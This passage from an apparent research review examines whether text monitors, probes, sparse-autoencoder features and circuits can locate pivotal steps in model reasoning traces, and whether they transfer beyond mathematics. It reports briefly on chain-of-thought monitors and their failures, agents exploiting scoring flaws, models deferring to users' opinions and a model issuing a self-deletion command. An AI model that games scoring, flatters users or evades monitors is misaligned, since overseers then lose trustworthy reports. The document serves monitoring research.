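Du and colleagues offer two explanations for the critics' better scores on wrong responses. One is that the consequential step in a wrong response is often the sentence that states a made-up final answer, and a critic can learn to flag such sentences without following the argument. The other is that obvious mistakes are easier to recognise than the steps that lead to a solution.

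Another of their results fits the first explanation. When they repeated the test with the correct answer as the chosen outcome, the critics' lead on wrong responses disappeared. A made-up answer at the end of a wrong response should matter less in this version, because the model was probably unlikely to reach the correct answer anyway. On right responses, the critics did at least as well as a random ranking. A more direct test would be to score the critics again without the final-answer sentences.

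If the cue explains much of the gap, the lower score on correct responses better measures how well critics recognise important reasoning. It is also the relevant score for anyone who wants to know how a model found a solution.

### Only mathematics so far

The study's out-of-distribution set is AMC 23, a mathematics competition the critics had not trained on. But three of the five training datasets come from AIME, a harder mathematics contest in the same American series. The results therefore measure how well critics transfer to a new contest, not to another kind of task.

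Even within mathematics, the scores vary by dataset. The Qwen3.6-27B critic scored about 0.25–0.30 on the AIME and AMC sets but 0.10–0.11 on GSM8K and MATH500, although its training data included problems from both GSM8K and MATH500. When the outcome was the correct answer, the order reversed and GSM8K became the easiest dataset.

Du and colleagues already have the data for a first test on judgement tasks. They measured advantage on 100 moral anecdotes but report no judge or critic scores for them. The traces without the expert's opinion in the prompt contain about 95 consequential steps, which should be enough for a rough score.

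Court cases might be especially hard for a text judge because models often repeat the facts. If only one of several mentions of Steven Brooks's 47 grams of cocaine swayed the verdict, the text judge would have to choose between nearly identical sentences, as with the two self-checks. For a short story, researchers would have to choose an outcome to measure before they could check the text judge.

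### Research that relies on reading traces

Many researchers treat traces as explanations. For *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues collected the 1,000 most recent papers, up to June 2025, that were at least eight pages long and mentioned chain of thought in the abstract. GPT-4o sorted the papers by how far their claims relied on traces to show how a model reaches its answers.

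In 18.6% of papers, the main method relied on the text of reasoning traces, for example to diagnose a model's errors. In another 3.1%, a claim about safety or readiness for use relied on it, bringing the total to 21.7%. A further 15.2% presented traces to people as explanations but did not base their main claims on them.

An earlier version of the audit, in *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), gave somewhat different figures.

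| Field | Earlier version | Later version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All papers | 244 of 1,000 (24%) | 217 of 1,000 (22%) |
| Medicine | 16 of 42 (38%) | 14 of 35 (40%) |
| Autonomous systems | 17 of 27 (63%) | 14 of 37 (38%) |
| Law (with finance in the later version) | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 13 (23%) |

The overall share and the share for medicine hardly changed, but the share for autonomous systems fell from 63% to 38%, so the count evidently depends on how one defines the field and the claim. The share for law and finance is very uncertain, since 3 papers out of 13 are compatible with a true share from about 8% to 50%.

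GPT-4o's sorting was also imperfect. Barez and colleagues labelled 100 papers without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and for 80% of the papers their label was within one level of GPT-4o's on a five-level scale. They report a false positive rate of 14.3%, a false positive being a paper that GPT-4o counted as relying on traces but in which they found no such claim or only a passing mention. The 21.7% may therefore be too high, unless GPT-4o missed a similar number of papers. They checked the papers in the high-stakes fields more closely, partly by hand.

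The audit shows how common the practice is, but it doesn't test whether the traces in those papers were misleading. Misleading traces could matter in medical diagnosis, for example. Barez and colleagues point out that a model might reach the right diagnosis by copying the answer from a similar case in its training data, and then write out textbook reasoning. A doctor could use that reasoning to check the diagnosis, but couldn't tell from it when the copying was likely to go wrong.

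### Tasks that need written reasoning

Traces may be more trustworthy when a model can't do the task without them. If the model has to write down intermediate results to use them, a reader can see those results too. Barez and colleagues credit this argument to several papers, including *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* by Emmons and colleagues (2025).

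The evaluation organisation METR tested a version of it in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). METR gave models mathematics problems that they had failed in all ten attempts, along with a clue to the answer. If a model then got the answer right, it had almost certainly used the clue. Some clues stated the answer, while others had to be worked out through a calculation or puzzle. METR measured how well each model could work out a clue without writing out its reasoning, and counted the clue as requiring a reasoning trace if the model gave the right answer a probability of 1% or less.

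Among 21,272 runs with clues of this kind, METR found only three in which the trace might have left out both the main steps of the working and any mention of the clue. Far fewer traces met a stricter standard, which required the model to acknowledge the clue. METR also had OpenAI's o3 read traces without seeing the clues and decide whether the model had used one. o3 caught 99.3% of the cases in which the model had used a clue, and it wrongly flagged 3.8% of the runs without a clue.

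The detector also caught about 99% of cases where the clue was simple enough for the models to use without written reasoning, so it can't have worked only because the models needed to reason in writing. METR acknowledges that the unnatural prompt it used to make the models rely on the clues may have led them to mention the clues more often than usual.

These results are compatible with the judges' poor scores. METR asked what a trace as a whole contains, while Du and colleagues asked which step changed the probability of the answer. A necessary step, such as a sum the model works out in every rollout, doesn't have to be pivotal. Working is more likely to be visible when it is necessary, but that doesn't help a reader find where the trace could have gone differently.

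A model can also depend on having a trace even when the trace's content doesn't matter. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, let models solve problems they had previously failed. They conclude that researchers should assess traces task by task.

The argument from necessity best fits procedural tasks with many dependent steps, such as long calculations and puzzles. It may also apply to agents that must plan many actions. Barez and colleagues mention a study in which traces revealed that agents were exploiting flaws in how researchers scored them. The argument doesn't apply to questions a model can answer from memory, or to problems that are easy for it.

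A model may or may not need its trace on judgement tasks, because it can always answer "guilty" without writing one. One could adapt METR's check by asking the model for a verdict many times without a trace and comparing the results with its verdicts after full traces. Similar distributions would give no evidence that the model needed the trace. Ri and colleagues made a similar comparison for refusals and found that switching off the thinking usually left the decision unchanged.

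For writing, the argument seems to offer little support, since thinking first barely raised one Qwen3 model's WritingBench score.

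## Probes, features and circuits on unfamiliar tasks

A probe uses the model's activations, so it might reveal that a step matters even when the wording gives no sign of it. Researchers have mostly tested probes on mathematics and other benchmark questions, so it's unclear whether they would work on a court case or an essay. The same is true of features and circuits, two more detailed ways to analyse activations.

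### How a linear probe works

To train a linear probe, a researcher runs the model on many texts, stores its activations at chosen tokens and gives each set of activations a label, such as "pivotal" or "not pivotal". If $h$ is the list of activations at one token, the probe computes

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h + b)}}$$

where $w$ contains one weight per activation, $w \cdot h$ is the sum of the activations multiplied by their weights, and $b$ is a constant. The result $p$ is an estimate of the probability that the label is "pivotal". Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the estimates fit the labels well, usually with a penalty on large weights. The model itself doesn't change.

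A probe takes thousands of activations per token as input, so it can fit a small set of labels by coincidence. Researchers therefore measure its accuracy on new examples, which should come from different questions because tokens from the same trace have similar activations.

Even high accuracy on new questions shows only that the activations contain information related to the label. A model reading the Brooks case almost certainly encodes that the text is in English, and a probe could detect this nearly every time, but the language doesn't affect the verdict. The probe may also detect something that is only correlated with the label. For example, if most pivotal steps in the training data came late in the trace, a probe could succeed by estimating position.

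### Reading a step's importance from activations

In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues trained probes to tell important steps from removable ones. To label the steps, they deleted some until a short subset remained that still led to the correct answer. They tested each subset by adding the start of an answer, such as "So the answer is", and sampling five completions, at least four of which had to be correct. The model also had to assign the shortened trace a fairly high probability, which ruled out subsets that jump straight to the result.

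They used only traces with a correct final answer, on problems the model got wrong at least four times out of five without a trace. Before looking for a subset, they removed steps that gave the answer away and cut the trace at the point where it became sufficient.

They compared three ways of choosing which steps to delete. The first used gradients, which measure how sensitive the probability of later steps is to an earlier one. The second had Gemini-2.5-Pro read the text and rank the steps. The third, a baseline, deleted steps in random order. A better method should leave fewer steps. Across five models and two collections of mathematics problems, gradients left 18–31% of the steps, random order 22–33% and Gemini 31–43%. Gemini did worse than random order in all ten comparisons. Gradients did better than random order in nine, but only by 2.5 percentage points on average.

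The gap between activations and text was larger for classifying single steps. On equal numbers of important and removable steps, probes were right about 80% of the time or more, while Gemini reached at most 60%. The main probe was a small neural network, but a linear probe with the same inputs scored only 2–5 points lower on HARP, the larger collection. Without the preceding text, the main probe's accuracy on HARP fell by 10–25 points. A step's activations depend only on the text up to that point, so the probes could recognise important steps before the model had written anything that used them.

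However, the probes were trained on many labelled steps, while Gemini was given no examples. A trained text classifier also scored lower than the probes, but it was much smaller than Gemini. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that access to the text alone is probably insufficient. One of their results suggests otherwise, because the probes worked about equally well on the activations of a different model processing the same trace. That model received only the text, so the text must contain the information, even though Gemini couldn't extract it when asked directly.

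The 80% may also be somewhat too high. The researchers appear to have split the labelled steps at random, which would put steps from the same trace in both the training and test data. They also reported the best test accuracy from any stage of training.

A step can be important in this sense without being pivotal. The test forces an immediate answer, so it probably favours calculations over plans, as forced-answer importance did.

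All the tests used mathematics, and Nikankin and colleagues leave coding and open-ended problems to future work. Their method would need changes for court cases because their filter would discard most of them. A model that guessed between two verdicts without a trace would differ from the final verdict at least four times out of five only 19% of the time.

### Recognising the benchmark instead of the reasoning

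A probe that seems to work across several kinds of reasoning may only be detecting which benchmark each question came from. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, using 250 questions for each of three kinds of reasoning. Deduction applies a rule to reach a necessary conclusion, induction generalises from examples, and abduction looks for the best explanation. The deduction questions came from LogiQA 2.0, the induction questions from ARC-Challenge and the abduction questions from αNLI.

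A linear probe on layer 32 of Qwen3-14B identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy, but this does not show that the model has three distinct ways of reasoning. All of the deductive questions, and no others, came from LogiQA, so the probe may have detected the dataset rather than the kind of reasoning. The activations also came from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning.

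Sahoo and colleagues used several controls to test what the probe detected. αNLI questions have two answer options, while LogiQA and ARC questions have four. A classifier given only the number of options scored 33.3%, no better than chance. This is odd, because the option count identifies αNLI, and guessing between the other two should bring accuracy to about 67%. With αNLI left out, the probe still separated LogiQA from ARC almost perfectly, so it didn't depend on the number of options.

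In their main control, they predicted each question's activations from its benchmark, its number of options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted the prediction and trained a new probe on the remainder. Accuracy fell from 100% to about 33.5%.

This control can't establish Sahoo and colleagues' conclusion that format explains all of the original accuracy. The prediction for a question is roughly the average activation for its benchmark. Subtracting it gives all three groups nearly the same average, which leaves a linear probe with almost nothing to use. This would happen even if the model reasoned in three different ways. The researchers acknowledge that the control may remove genuine signal, and they leave for future work a gentler version that doesn't use the benchmark's identity. So the experiment shows that the 100% accuracy isn't evidence of separate kinds of reasoning,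 but not that the model has only one kind.

Their other tests don't settle the question either. They compared each written response with descriptions of the three kinds of reasoning, and the closest description was the intended one 42.5% of the time. That match is weak, but with several hundred responses it is clearly better than the 33.3% expected by chance. They also pushed the activations from one kind of reasoning towards another on questions the model had got wrong. This corrected 40.0% of the answers, compared with 31.7% for pushes in random directions, but with at most 15 questions that is a difference of about one answer.

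The same problem could affect a probe for pivotal steps. In Du and colleagues' data for thinking mode, about 0.5% of mathematics steps were pivotal, compared with 5.0% of steps about moral anecdotes. Suppose someone trained a probe on equal numbers of steps from both, and it learned only to tell an anecdote from a mathematics problem. About 91% of the pivotal steps and 49% of the other steps would come from anecdotes. The probe's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random pivotal step above a random other step (counting ties as half), would be

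$$\frac{1 + 0.91 - 0.49}{2} = 0.71$$

The probe couldn't pick out a single pivotal step within either task, even though it looks useful because its score is above the 0.5 expected by chance. Testing it on each task separately would reveal this failure.

### Transfer between 25 tasks

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) avoided this confound in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* by training each probe on one task and testing it on another. They used GSM8K, StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that require several facts) and 23 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, which they grouped into six types of reasoning.

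They gave the model each question twice, asking once for step-by-step reasoning and once for just the answer. They then copied the activations from one token of the reasoning trace into the last position of the answer-only prompt, at the same layer, and let the model answer. They labelled the activations "recovering" if the answer was correct and "failed" if it wasn't. On average, 17% of the activations were recovering for Llama 3.1 8B and 28% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

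The label shows whether a single token's activations are enough to produce the right answer, not whether a step changed the outcome, so how well these probes transfer is only indirect evidence about probes for pivotal steps.

The table gives the average AUROC. To show what this means in practice, the last column gives the estimated share of Llama's highest-scoring 10% of activations that are actually recovering.

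| Where the probe was tested | Llama | Qwen | Correct flags, Llama |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New questions from its own task | 0.84 | 0.80 | 64% |
| Another task of the same type | 0.71 | 0.67 | 42% |
| A task of a different type | 0.65 | 0.62 | 33% |
| Random flags | 0.50 | 0.50 | 17% |

The estimates assume that the scores of recovering and failed activations are normally distributed with the same spread. On that assumption, a probe from a different type of task would do about twice as well as random flags, but two thirds of its flags would be wrong.

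For each model, the probes did better than chance in 587 of the 600 pairs of different tasks. Early tokens were recovering more often than late ones, so a probe could have succeeded by estimating a token's position. To test this, Mehrafarin and Konstas trained control probes on labels shuffled among tokens at the same position. These transferred with an AUROC of 0.52 for Llama and 0.51 for Qwen, so position explains very little of the original probes' success.

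For Llama, probes transferred worst to and from arithmetic, averaging 0.55–0.60 from arithmetic to the other types and 0.55–0.63 in the opposite direction. At 0.57, only about 24% of flags would be correct. This is discouraging for tools validated on mathematics, which would have to make the same kind of transfer. Mehrafarin and Konstas suggest that arithmetic differs because it requires multi-step computation. The arithmetic tasks were also the only ones with numeric answers, which may be part of the reason.

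Probes that transfer only somewhat better than chance would be even less useful for finding pivotal steps, because those steps are rarer. If 2% of steps were pivotal and a probe had an AUROC of 0.65, fewer than 5% of the steps it flagged would be pivotal. AUROC also measures only how well a probe ranks steps. Setting the score above which a step counts as pivotal on a new task would require some labelled steps from that task.

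Some of the 25 tasks resemble judgement tasks. In Causal Judgement, the model decides whether one thing caused another in a short story. A probe trained and tested on this task scored 0.80 for Llama but 0.52 for Qwen, which is close to chance. In Movie Recommendation, the model picks a film similar to four others, and in Ruin Names it picks the funniest edit of a name. For each of these two tasks, probes trained and tested on it scored 0.75–0.83. A probe can therefore work where the answer depends partly on taste, but none of the 25 tasks is open-ended, and even the judgement-like ones have an answer key and a short list of options.

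### Cleaned labels and failed steering

Flawed labels can inflate a probe's accuracy. Jia and Mu trained probes to predict whether Gemma would ignore, correct or follow an error that they had planted in a trace. They first labelled the outcomes with simple rules, which counted words such as "wait" and "actually" as signs of a correction. Some of the planted errors contained such words, so the labels partly depended on the kind of error planted. The probe was 99.9% accurate with these labels, but 75.0% accurate on the same activations after a language model relabelled the outcomes.

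The best probe for the three outcomes reached 75.3% accuracy, only 8.1 points better than always guessing the most common outcome.

Jia and Mu also pooled three benchmarks, so their probes may have scored higher by picking up which benchmark a problem came from. By their labels, Gemma ignored 94.5% of errors on GSM8K but only about 40% on MMLU and BBH. Their best probe for whether Gemma ignored the error was right 79.4% of the time, while always guessing "ignored" would have scored 67.2%. The 67.2% figure implies that GSM8K supplied about half of the sample. If so, guessing "ignored" for GSM8K and "not ignored" for the other two would have scored about 78%.

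On 198 outcomes labelled by a person, the probe scored 66.7%, compared with 60.6% for always guessing "ignored", but the results varied widely by benchmark. The probe beat that baseline by 21 points on MMLU, equalled it on GSM8K and did 6 points worse on BBH. So the activations seem to contain a real signal on MMLU.

To test whether the model uses what a probe reads, researchers can try steering. They add a multiple of some direction $d$ to the activations while the model writes:

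$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha d$$

If $d$ represents following an error, changing $\alpha$ should make the model follow errors more or less often. Jia and Mu tried this with the direction from a probe at layer 21 and generated 11,556 continuations in all. Steering never changed the outcome in 726 attempts on cases where Gemma had ignored the error. It had almost no effect on cases where Gemma had followed the error, and random directions had just as much effect.

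Steering with eight directions at once was slightly more effective. At the strongest setting, it changed the outcome in 14 of the 57 cases where Gemma had followed the error (24.6%, 95% confidence interval 15% to 37%). This was the best result from 66 settings, so the true effect may be smaller.

Steering with a probe's weights can fail even when the model uses the information, because the weights can be a poor choice of direction. Suppose one activation equals $s + n$, where $s$ is the property of interest and $n$ is unrelated noise, and a second activation equals $n$. A good probe recovers $s$ by subtracting the second from the first, so its weights are 1 and −1. Changing $s$ affects only the first activation, but steering with the probe's weights would also alter the second, which the model may use for something else.

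This seems to be common in practice. Mehrafarin and Konstas compared their probes' weights with the direction in which recovering and failed activations actually differ. The median cosine similarity was only 0.30 for Llama and 0.23 for Qwen. Jia and Mu tried a set of directions that included the average difference between outcomes, but it worked less well than the set taken from probe weights. A poor choice of direction is therefore unlikely to fully explain their result.

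Mehrafarin and Konstas also found that the signal probes share across questions isn't enough to solve them. For each question, they averaged the recovering activations and subtracted half the average of the failed ones. They then rotated the last activations of the direct prompt to point in that direction. This raised Llama's accuracy from 46% to 85%, above the 69% it reached with a written trace. However, they used the answer key to select the recovering activations, which are the ones that produced the correct answer, so the direction may partly encode that answer.

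Steering along the average of these directions over all the questions in a task left accuracy at 46%, even on those same questions. A probe can therefore transfer between tasks even when steering along a shared direction doesn't improve accuracy within one task.

### Sparse-autoencoder features

Each activation may be involved in representing many unrelated concepts, which makes activations hard to interpret one at a time. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites them as a combination of more interpretable parts, called features:

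$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 h + b_1), \qquad \hat{h} = W_2 f + b_2$$

The list $f$ is usually much longer than $h$. The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training makes $\hat{h}$ close to $h$ while keeping most of the numbers in $f$ at zero. Researchers work out what a feature represents by looking at the texts in which it is active. One could then look for a feature that is active at pivotal steps in one task and check whether it is also active at pivotal steps in another.

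The evidence on new kinds of data concerns simpler properties of a text. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) looked for features that show whether a question is answerable. On the kind of data used to select them, the best features were right about 80% of the time, compared with 90% for linear probes. Results varied widely on other datasets. A few features matched the linear probe on one, but both methods did much worse on another. Linear probes from different training runs closely resembled one another, but the best features did not, so choosing a feature seems less reliable than training a probe.

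A feature's description can also make it seem more general than it is. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested whether probes built on features failed on new data because they used features only accidentally connected to the label. On three tasks where the probes had done badly, the researchers had a language model describe each feature and removed those that looked irrelevant. This raised accuracy, but by much less than it had fallen on the new data. They concluded that even relevant features may respond differently when the data changes.

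*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) explains mathematically why both methods can fail on new combinations of concepts. They can fail when a model represents more concepts than it has activations, because the concepts' directions then overlap. Suppose a model has two activations and represents concept A as $(1, 0)$, B as $(0, 1)$ and C as $(0.7, 0.7)$. A probe can detect A in texts that contain only A or B by checking whether the first activation is above 0.5. But it wrongly detects A in a text that contains only C, because the first activation is 0.7.

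A sparse autoencoder can make similar mistakes because it computes every feature with one fixed formula. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* recommends a separate search on each text for the few concepts that best explain its activations. In a toy example, this recovered the right concepts where the autoencoder failed. It is harder to check whether the method works in a real model, because nobody knows the true concepts.

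### Circuits

A circuit is a small part of the model responsible for a particular behaviour. It consists of components, such as attention heads, and the connections between them. A common example of such a behaviour is completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". To find the components involved, researchers change the sentence so that the right answer changes, copy activations from one version into the other, and see which components affect the model's answer. With large models they usually estimate these effects, because testing every component separately takes too long.

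In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether circuits are specific to a task. They studied five models on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions. For each example, they selected the 10% of components with the highest scores and defined a task's circuit as the components selected in at least half of its examples.

Disabling a task's own circuit hurt accuracy on that task about as much as disabling another task's circuit. The difference was 0.7 percentage points with one scoring method and 5.4 with another. The effects were similar because the circuits shared many components, mostly the large blocks that process each token after attention. With the first scoring method, circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, where 1 means identical. Circuits for the same task from the two scoring methods overlapped by only 0.23,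 so the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

Circuits of individual neurons were much more specific, and disabling a task's own circuit did far more damage than disabling another task's. But they were inconsistent across examples. In a typical case, only about 4% of the neurons selected for one example belonged to the task's common circuit. Li and Subramani also report preliminary evidence that circuits made of features don't solve this inconsistency.

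Circuits appear more specific in another study, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They disabled everything outside a circuit $C$ and measured how much of the model's preference for the right answer remained:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the model's preference for the correct answer over an alternative, $G$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with the whole circuit disabled too. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a circuit for addition had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on questions about which object is in which box. A circuit for the box questions had a faithfulness of 0.60 on those questions and 0.12 on addition.

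These results don't contradict those of Li and Subramani, because the tests differ. Disabling a circuit tests whether a task needs those components, while keeping only the circuit tests whether they are enough. Rai and colleagues also selected connections, while Li and Subramani selected components. Two tasks can need the same large components but depend on different connections between them.

A circuit may not work even on other variants of its own task. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task, differing in details such as wording or the number of people in a sentence. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 neither did. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for naming the first object listed in a prompt had a faithfulness of 0.93, which fell to 0.27 when the question was about the eighth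 object.

Even a faithful circuit may combine several mechanisms. When Rai and colleagues mixed addition with box questions, the usual procedure found one circuit with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions. Most of its connections came from the circuits for the separate tasks. A researcher who pooled mathematics problems and court cases could find one circuit that worked on both, even if the model handled them quite differently.

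Some parts of circuits carry over between tasks. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) cites earlier work that found shared components between the Mary-and-John task and a task about coloured objects. It also found that attention heads selected with symbolic prompts still had some effect on prompts in ordinary language. But both sets of prompts required a yes or no, so the heads may help to produce that kind of answer rather than weigh evidence. Similarly, a circuit shared by two kinds of court case could just help to produce the word "guilty" after other parts of the model have weighed the evidence.

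These circuit studies mostly examined short prompts with single-token answers. To study a pivotal step in a court case, one could cut the reasoning trace after that step, add "VERDICT:" and map how the step affects the next token. Comparing the circuits from several cases would show whether the same connections carry the effect each time. But a circuit found this way would explain only the forced verdict, not the one the model would reach after further reasoning.

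## How validity across tasks is tested, and what fails without it

To test whether a tool works across tasks, researchers develop it on one kind of task and score it on another. They call a test in-distribution if its examples resemble the ones they used to develop the tool, and out-of-distribution if they don't. Few studies have run several kinds of tool on the same out-of-distribution test.

### Nine questions about a trace

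The widest comparison comes from Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues, in *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*, a 2026 post that they expanded into a conference paper, *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*. They looked for questions about traces that a strong language model often can't answer by reading, and settled on nine:

- Will the model stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens?
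- Will Gemma 3 27B, after a user has repeatedly told it that its answer is wrong, issue a command that supposedly deletes it?
- Will this trace make the model report more or less confidence in its decision than usual?
- Did the model agree with the user only because the user had stated an opinion?
- Did the model take its answer from a hint attributed to a Stanford professor?
- Does this trace reach the model's usual answer or a rarer one?
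- Is this trace longer or shorter than usual for its prompt?
- How undecided is the model at this point in the trace?
- Which sentences should one keep when shortening the trace?

Most of the labels come from rollouts, so they don't depend on anyone's interpretation. For the question about stopping, Ivanova and colleagues sampled 50 continuations from each point in a trace. They labelled a point "yes" if at least 45 continuations ended the trace 20 to 60 tokens later, and "no" if at least 45 went on for more than 200 tokens. They discarded points that met neither threshold, which makes the labels reliable but the examples more clear-cut than those a monitor would have to classify in use.

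The methods compared were GPT-5.2 as a text monitor, three kinds of probe, and TF-IDF. TF-IDF counts how often each word occurs in a trace and gives less weight to words that occur in most traces, and a simple classifier then uses the weighted counts. TF-IDF is a useful baseline because it can't follow an argument.

For the yes-or-no questions, the score is

$$\text{score} = \text{true positive rate} \times \text{true negative rate}$$

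A coin flip scores $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. A method that answers "yes" at random 93% of the time scores $0.93 \times 0.07 \approx 0.07$, so a score below 0.25 may result only from a badly placed threshold for "yes". AUROC avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a choice of threshold.

| Question | Training data for the transfer test | Test data | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stopping soon | Mixture of dilemmas, chemistry, reading comprehension and BIG-Bench Hard | Mathematics problems | Probes had AUROC above 0.90; monitors scored below chance |
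| Self-deletion | The same mixture | Mathematics and logic puzzles | Linear and feature probes scored best |
| Reported confidence | Ethical dilemmas | Mathematics and logic puzzles | All methods near chance |
| Deference to the user | Moral anecdotes | Sarcasm in online comments | Probes and monitors fell to chance |
| Use of the hint | Moral dilemmas and some science questions | Physical common sense | Attention probe scored best, at 0.67 |
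| Usual or rare answer | Mostly moral dilemmas | Physical common sense | Most methods near chance |
| How undecided | Graduate science questions | Four other sets, including reading comprehension and medicine | Typically worse than guessing the average |

The most encouraging result for probes is that, after training on a data mixture the post calls non-mathematical, they could detect when a mathematics trace was about to end. GPT-5.2 predicted that nearly every trace was about to end, probably because each excerpt stopped just before the model stated an answer. In one trace, the model found the answer 16 and then checked it 13 times without changing it. However, the test set has only 58 examples, and the ends of traces may look more alike across tasks than pivotal steps do.

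The test of reported confidence moves from judgement tasks to mathematics. Methods fail it, but the failure is hard to interpret because none scored above 0.48 even on new dilemmas. The task is also indirect. When the model rates its confidence, its context contains its visible response but not its earlier trace, so a method has to predict the response from the trace and then the rating from the response.

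A linear probe for detecting deference to the user scored 0.81 on new moral anecdotes, and GPT-5.2 with examples scored 0.83. Both fell to chance on sarcasm, so they may not have been detecting deference even on the anecdotes. The model being studied was generally less certain in traces where it deferred, and a baseline that used only this uncertainty reached an AUROC of 0.83 on the sarcasm data.

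For the hint, GPT-5.2 without examples fell from 0.77 to 0.46 and TF-IDF from 0.65 to 0.40, while the attention probe rose from 0.60 to 0.67. That rise could easily be noise, because the new data contain 1,196 traces but only 20 questions, and traces for the same question resemble one another. In an earlier version, where the hint could point to a wrong answer, monitors reached an AUROC above 0.96, often by checking whether the model's answer was right. Ivanova and colleagues made every hint correct to prevent this. A monitor validated on mathematics could be accurate because of the same shortcut, which isn't available for a verdict with no answer key.

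A method's score can be stable across datasets because the method performs at chance on both. On the question about rare answers, TF-IDF scored 0.246 at first and 0.241 on new data, and both scores are at chance. The post calls TF-IDF the most stable method on this question because it kept 98% of its score.

A method can also fail only because its scale is wrong. Estimates of how undecided the model is are scored with $R^2$, which is 0 for always guessing the average and negative for anything worse. The attention probe's $R^2$ fell from 0.42 to a median of −0.88 across the four new datasets. Suppose a probe's estimates are all 0.3 too high but otherwise perfect, and the true values have a standard deviation of 0.1. Then $R^2 = 1 - 0.3^2/0.1^2 = -8$, although the probe ranks every moment correctly. Ivanova and colleagues think something like this happened, because average uncertainty was about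 0.03 nats on reading comprehension and 0.45 on BIG-Bench questions.

The conference paper also tested human reviewers and monitors with optimised prompts, and both were often no better than chance. The monitors' results make it less likely that the post's monitors failed only because they lacked a good prompt. No method was best on every task. An ensemble of all the methods beat the human reviewers on six of seven tasks, but this shows little if the reviewers were often guessing. *When “Just Read the Chain of Thought” Fails*, an earlier version with five tasks, reported a simpler contrast between methods trained for a task, which did well, and general monitors, which transferred poorly.

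None of the transfers in the table goes from procedural to open-ended tasks. Three train wholly or partly on dilemmas and test on mathematics. Tools validated on mathematics would have to transfer in the opposite direction to work on open-ended tasks. Each task also uses traces from a single model.

### The task closest to finding pivotal steps

Of the nine tasks, only shortening the trace requires a method to pick out important sentences. Ivanova and colleagues cut a trace and kept the five sentences before the cut. Each method then chose 3 to 20 earlier sentences to keep as well. The researchers made the model answer from the shortened text and measured how much the answer probabilities changed. They also measured the change in the model's predictions for the next sentence.

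Attention was best at preserving the next sentence, but for the answer it often missed an early sentence that stated a key result. Trying every candidate revealed these sentences, and the best one was often at the very start of the trace, which attention rarely selected. GPT-5.2 also mostly chose recent sentences, with a weaker preference for the opening ones. No method did particularly well, and which one or two sentences were dropped could matter about as much as dropping nearly all of them.

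The 41 questions include science problems, puzzles and everyday moral dilemmas, but the post pools the results. Averaging the results separately for each source would show whether attention or GPT-5.2 does worse on dilemmas than on science, with the methods held constant. The test would still use forced answers, which favour steps that state results over steps that plan.

### Passing a trace to another model

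Pal, Bau and Singh (*Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, 2026) tested whether one model's trace leads other models to the same answer. They used five open-weight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They had a language model remove any explicit statement of the answer from each trace, then gave the trace to the other models in place of their own reasoning.

On MedCalc-Bench, which requires calculating a clinical value from a patient's notes, agreement between models rose from a baseline of 25% to 66%. On Instruction Induction, where a model sees five pairs of inputs and outputs and describes the rule connecting them, it rose from 54% to 62%. The smaller rise doesn't show that traces matter less on Instruction Induction, because agreement there is a similarity score between two texts. Different rules can get partial credit, and two wordings of the same rule can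 score below 100%. The answers are free-form, but the task isn't open-ended, because each set of pairs has one intended rule.

Some of the agreement was on wrong answers. GPT-OSS-20B got 45% of the medical calculations right with no trace, but only 24% with a trace from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. With a better trace, from GPT-OSS-20B, OpenThinker-7B improved from 18% to 44%. In another experiment, extra training for one small model raised the agreement its traces produced from 0.11 to 0.39, but the receiving models' accuracy did not improve (0.30 to 0.29).

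So a trace can steer other models, for better or worse, but Pal and colleagues test each trace only as a whole. They don't measure which sentences steer the other models, or whether the model that wrote those sentences needed them. One could extend the test by deleting the sentences that a tool flags and checking whether agreement falls more than it does after deleting random ones. Like shuffling a trace, this could miss a plan that mattered only because of the calculation it led to.

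### How much agreement noise allows

Agreement between tools is easier to collect than interventions, but noise limits how high it can go. A measure's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from real differences between steps. If the random errors in two measures are independent, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}$$

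With reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, the square root is about 0.55. Two perfectly related measures would then correlate at about 0.55, and an observed 0.22 would imply an underlying correlation of $0.22/0.55 = 0.40$. The 0.22 is the correlation that Bogdan and colleagues found between receiver-head scores and resampling in mathematics, but the reliabilities are assumed. Attention weights for a fixed trace are the same every time, so one could argue for a reliability of 1 instead of 0.6. The implied correlation would then be 0.31. Noise therefore explains some of the disagreement, though probably not most of it. (The formula is only approximate for rank correlations.)

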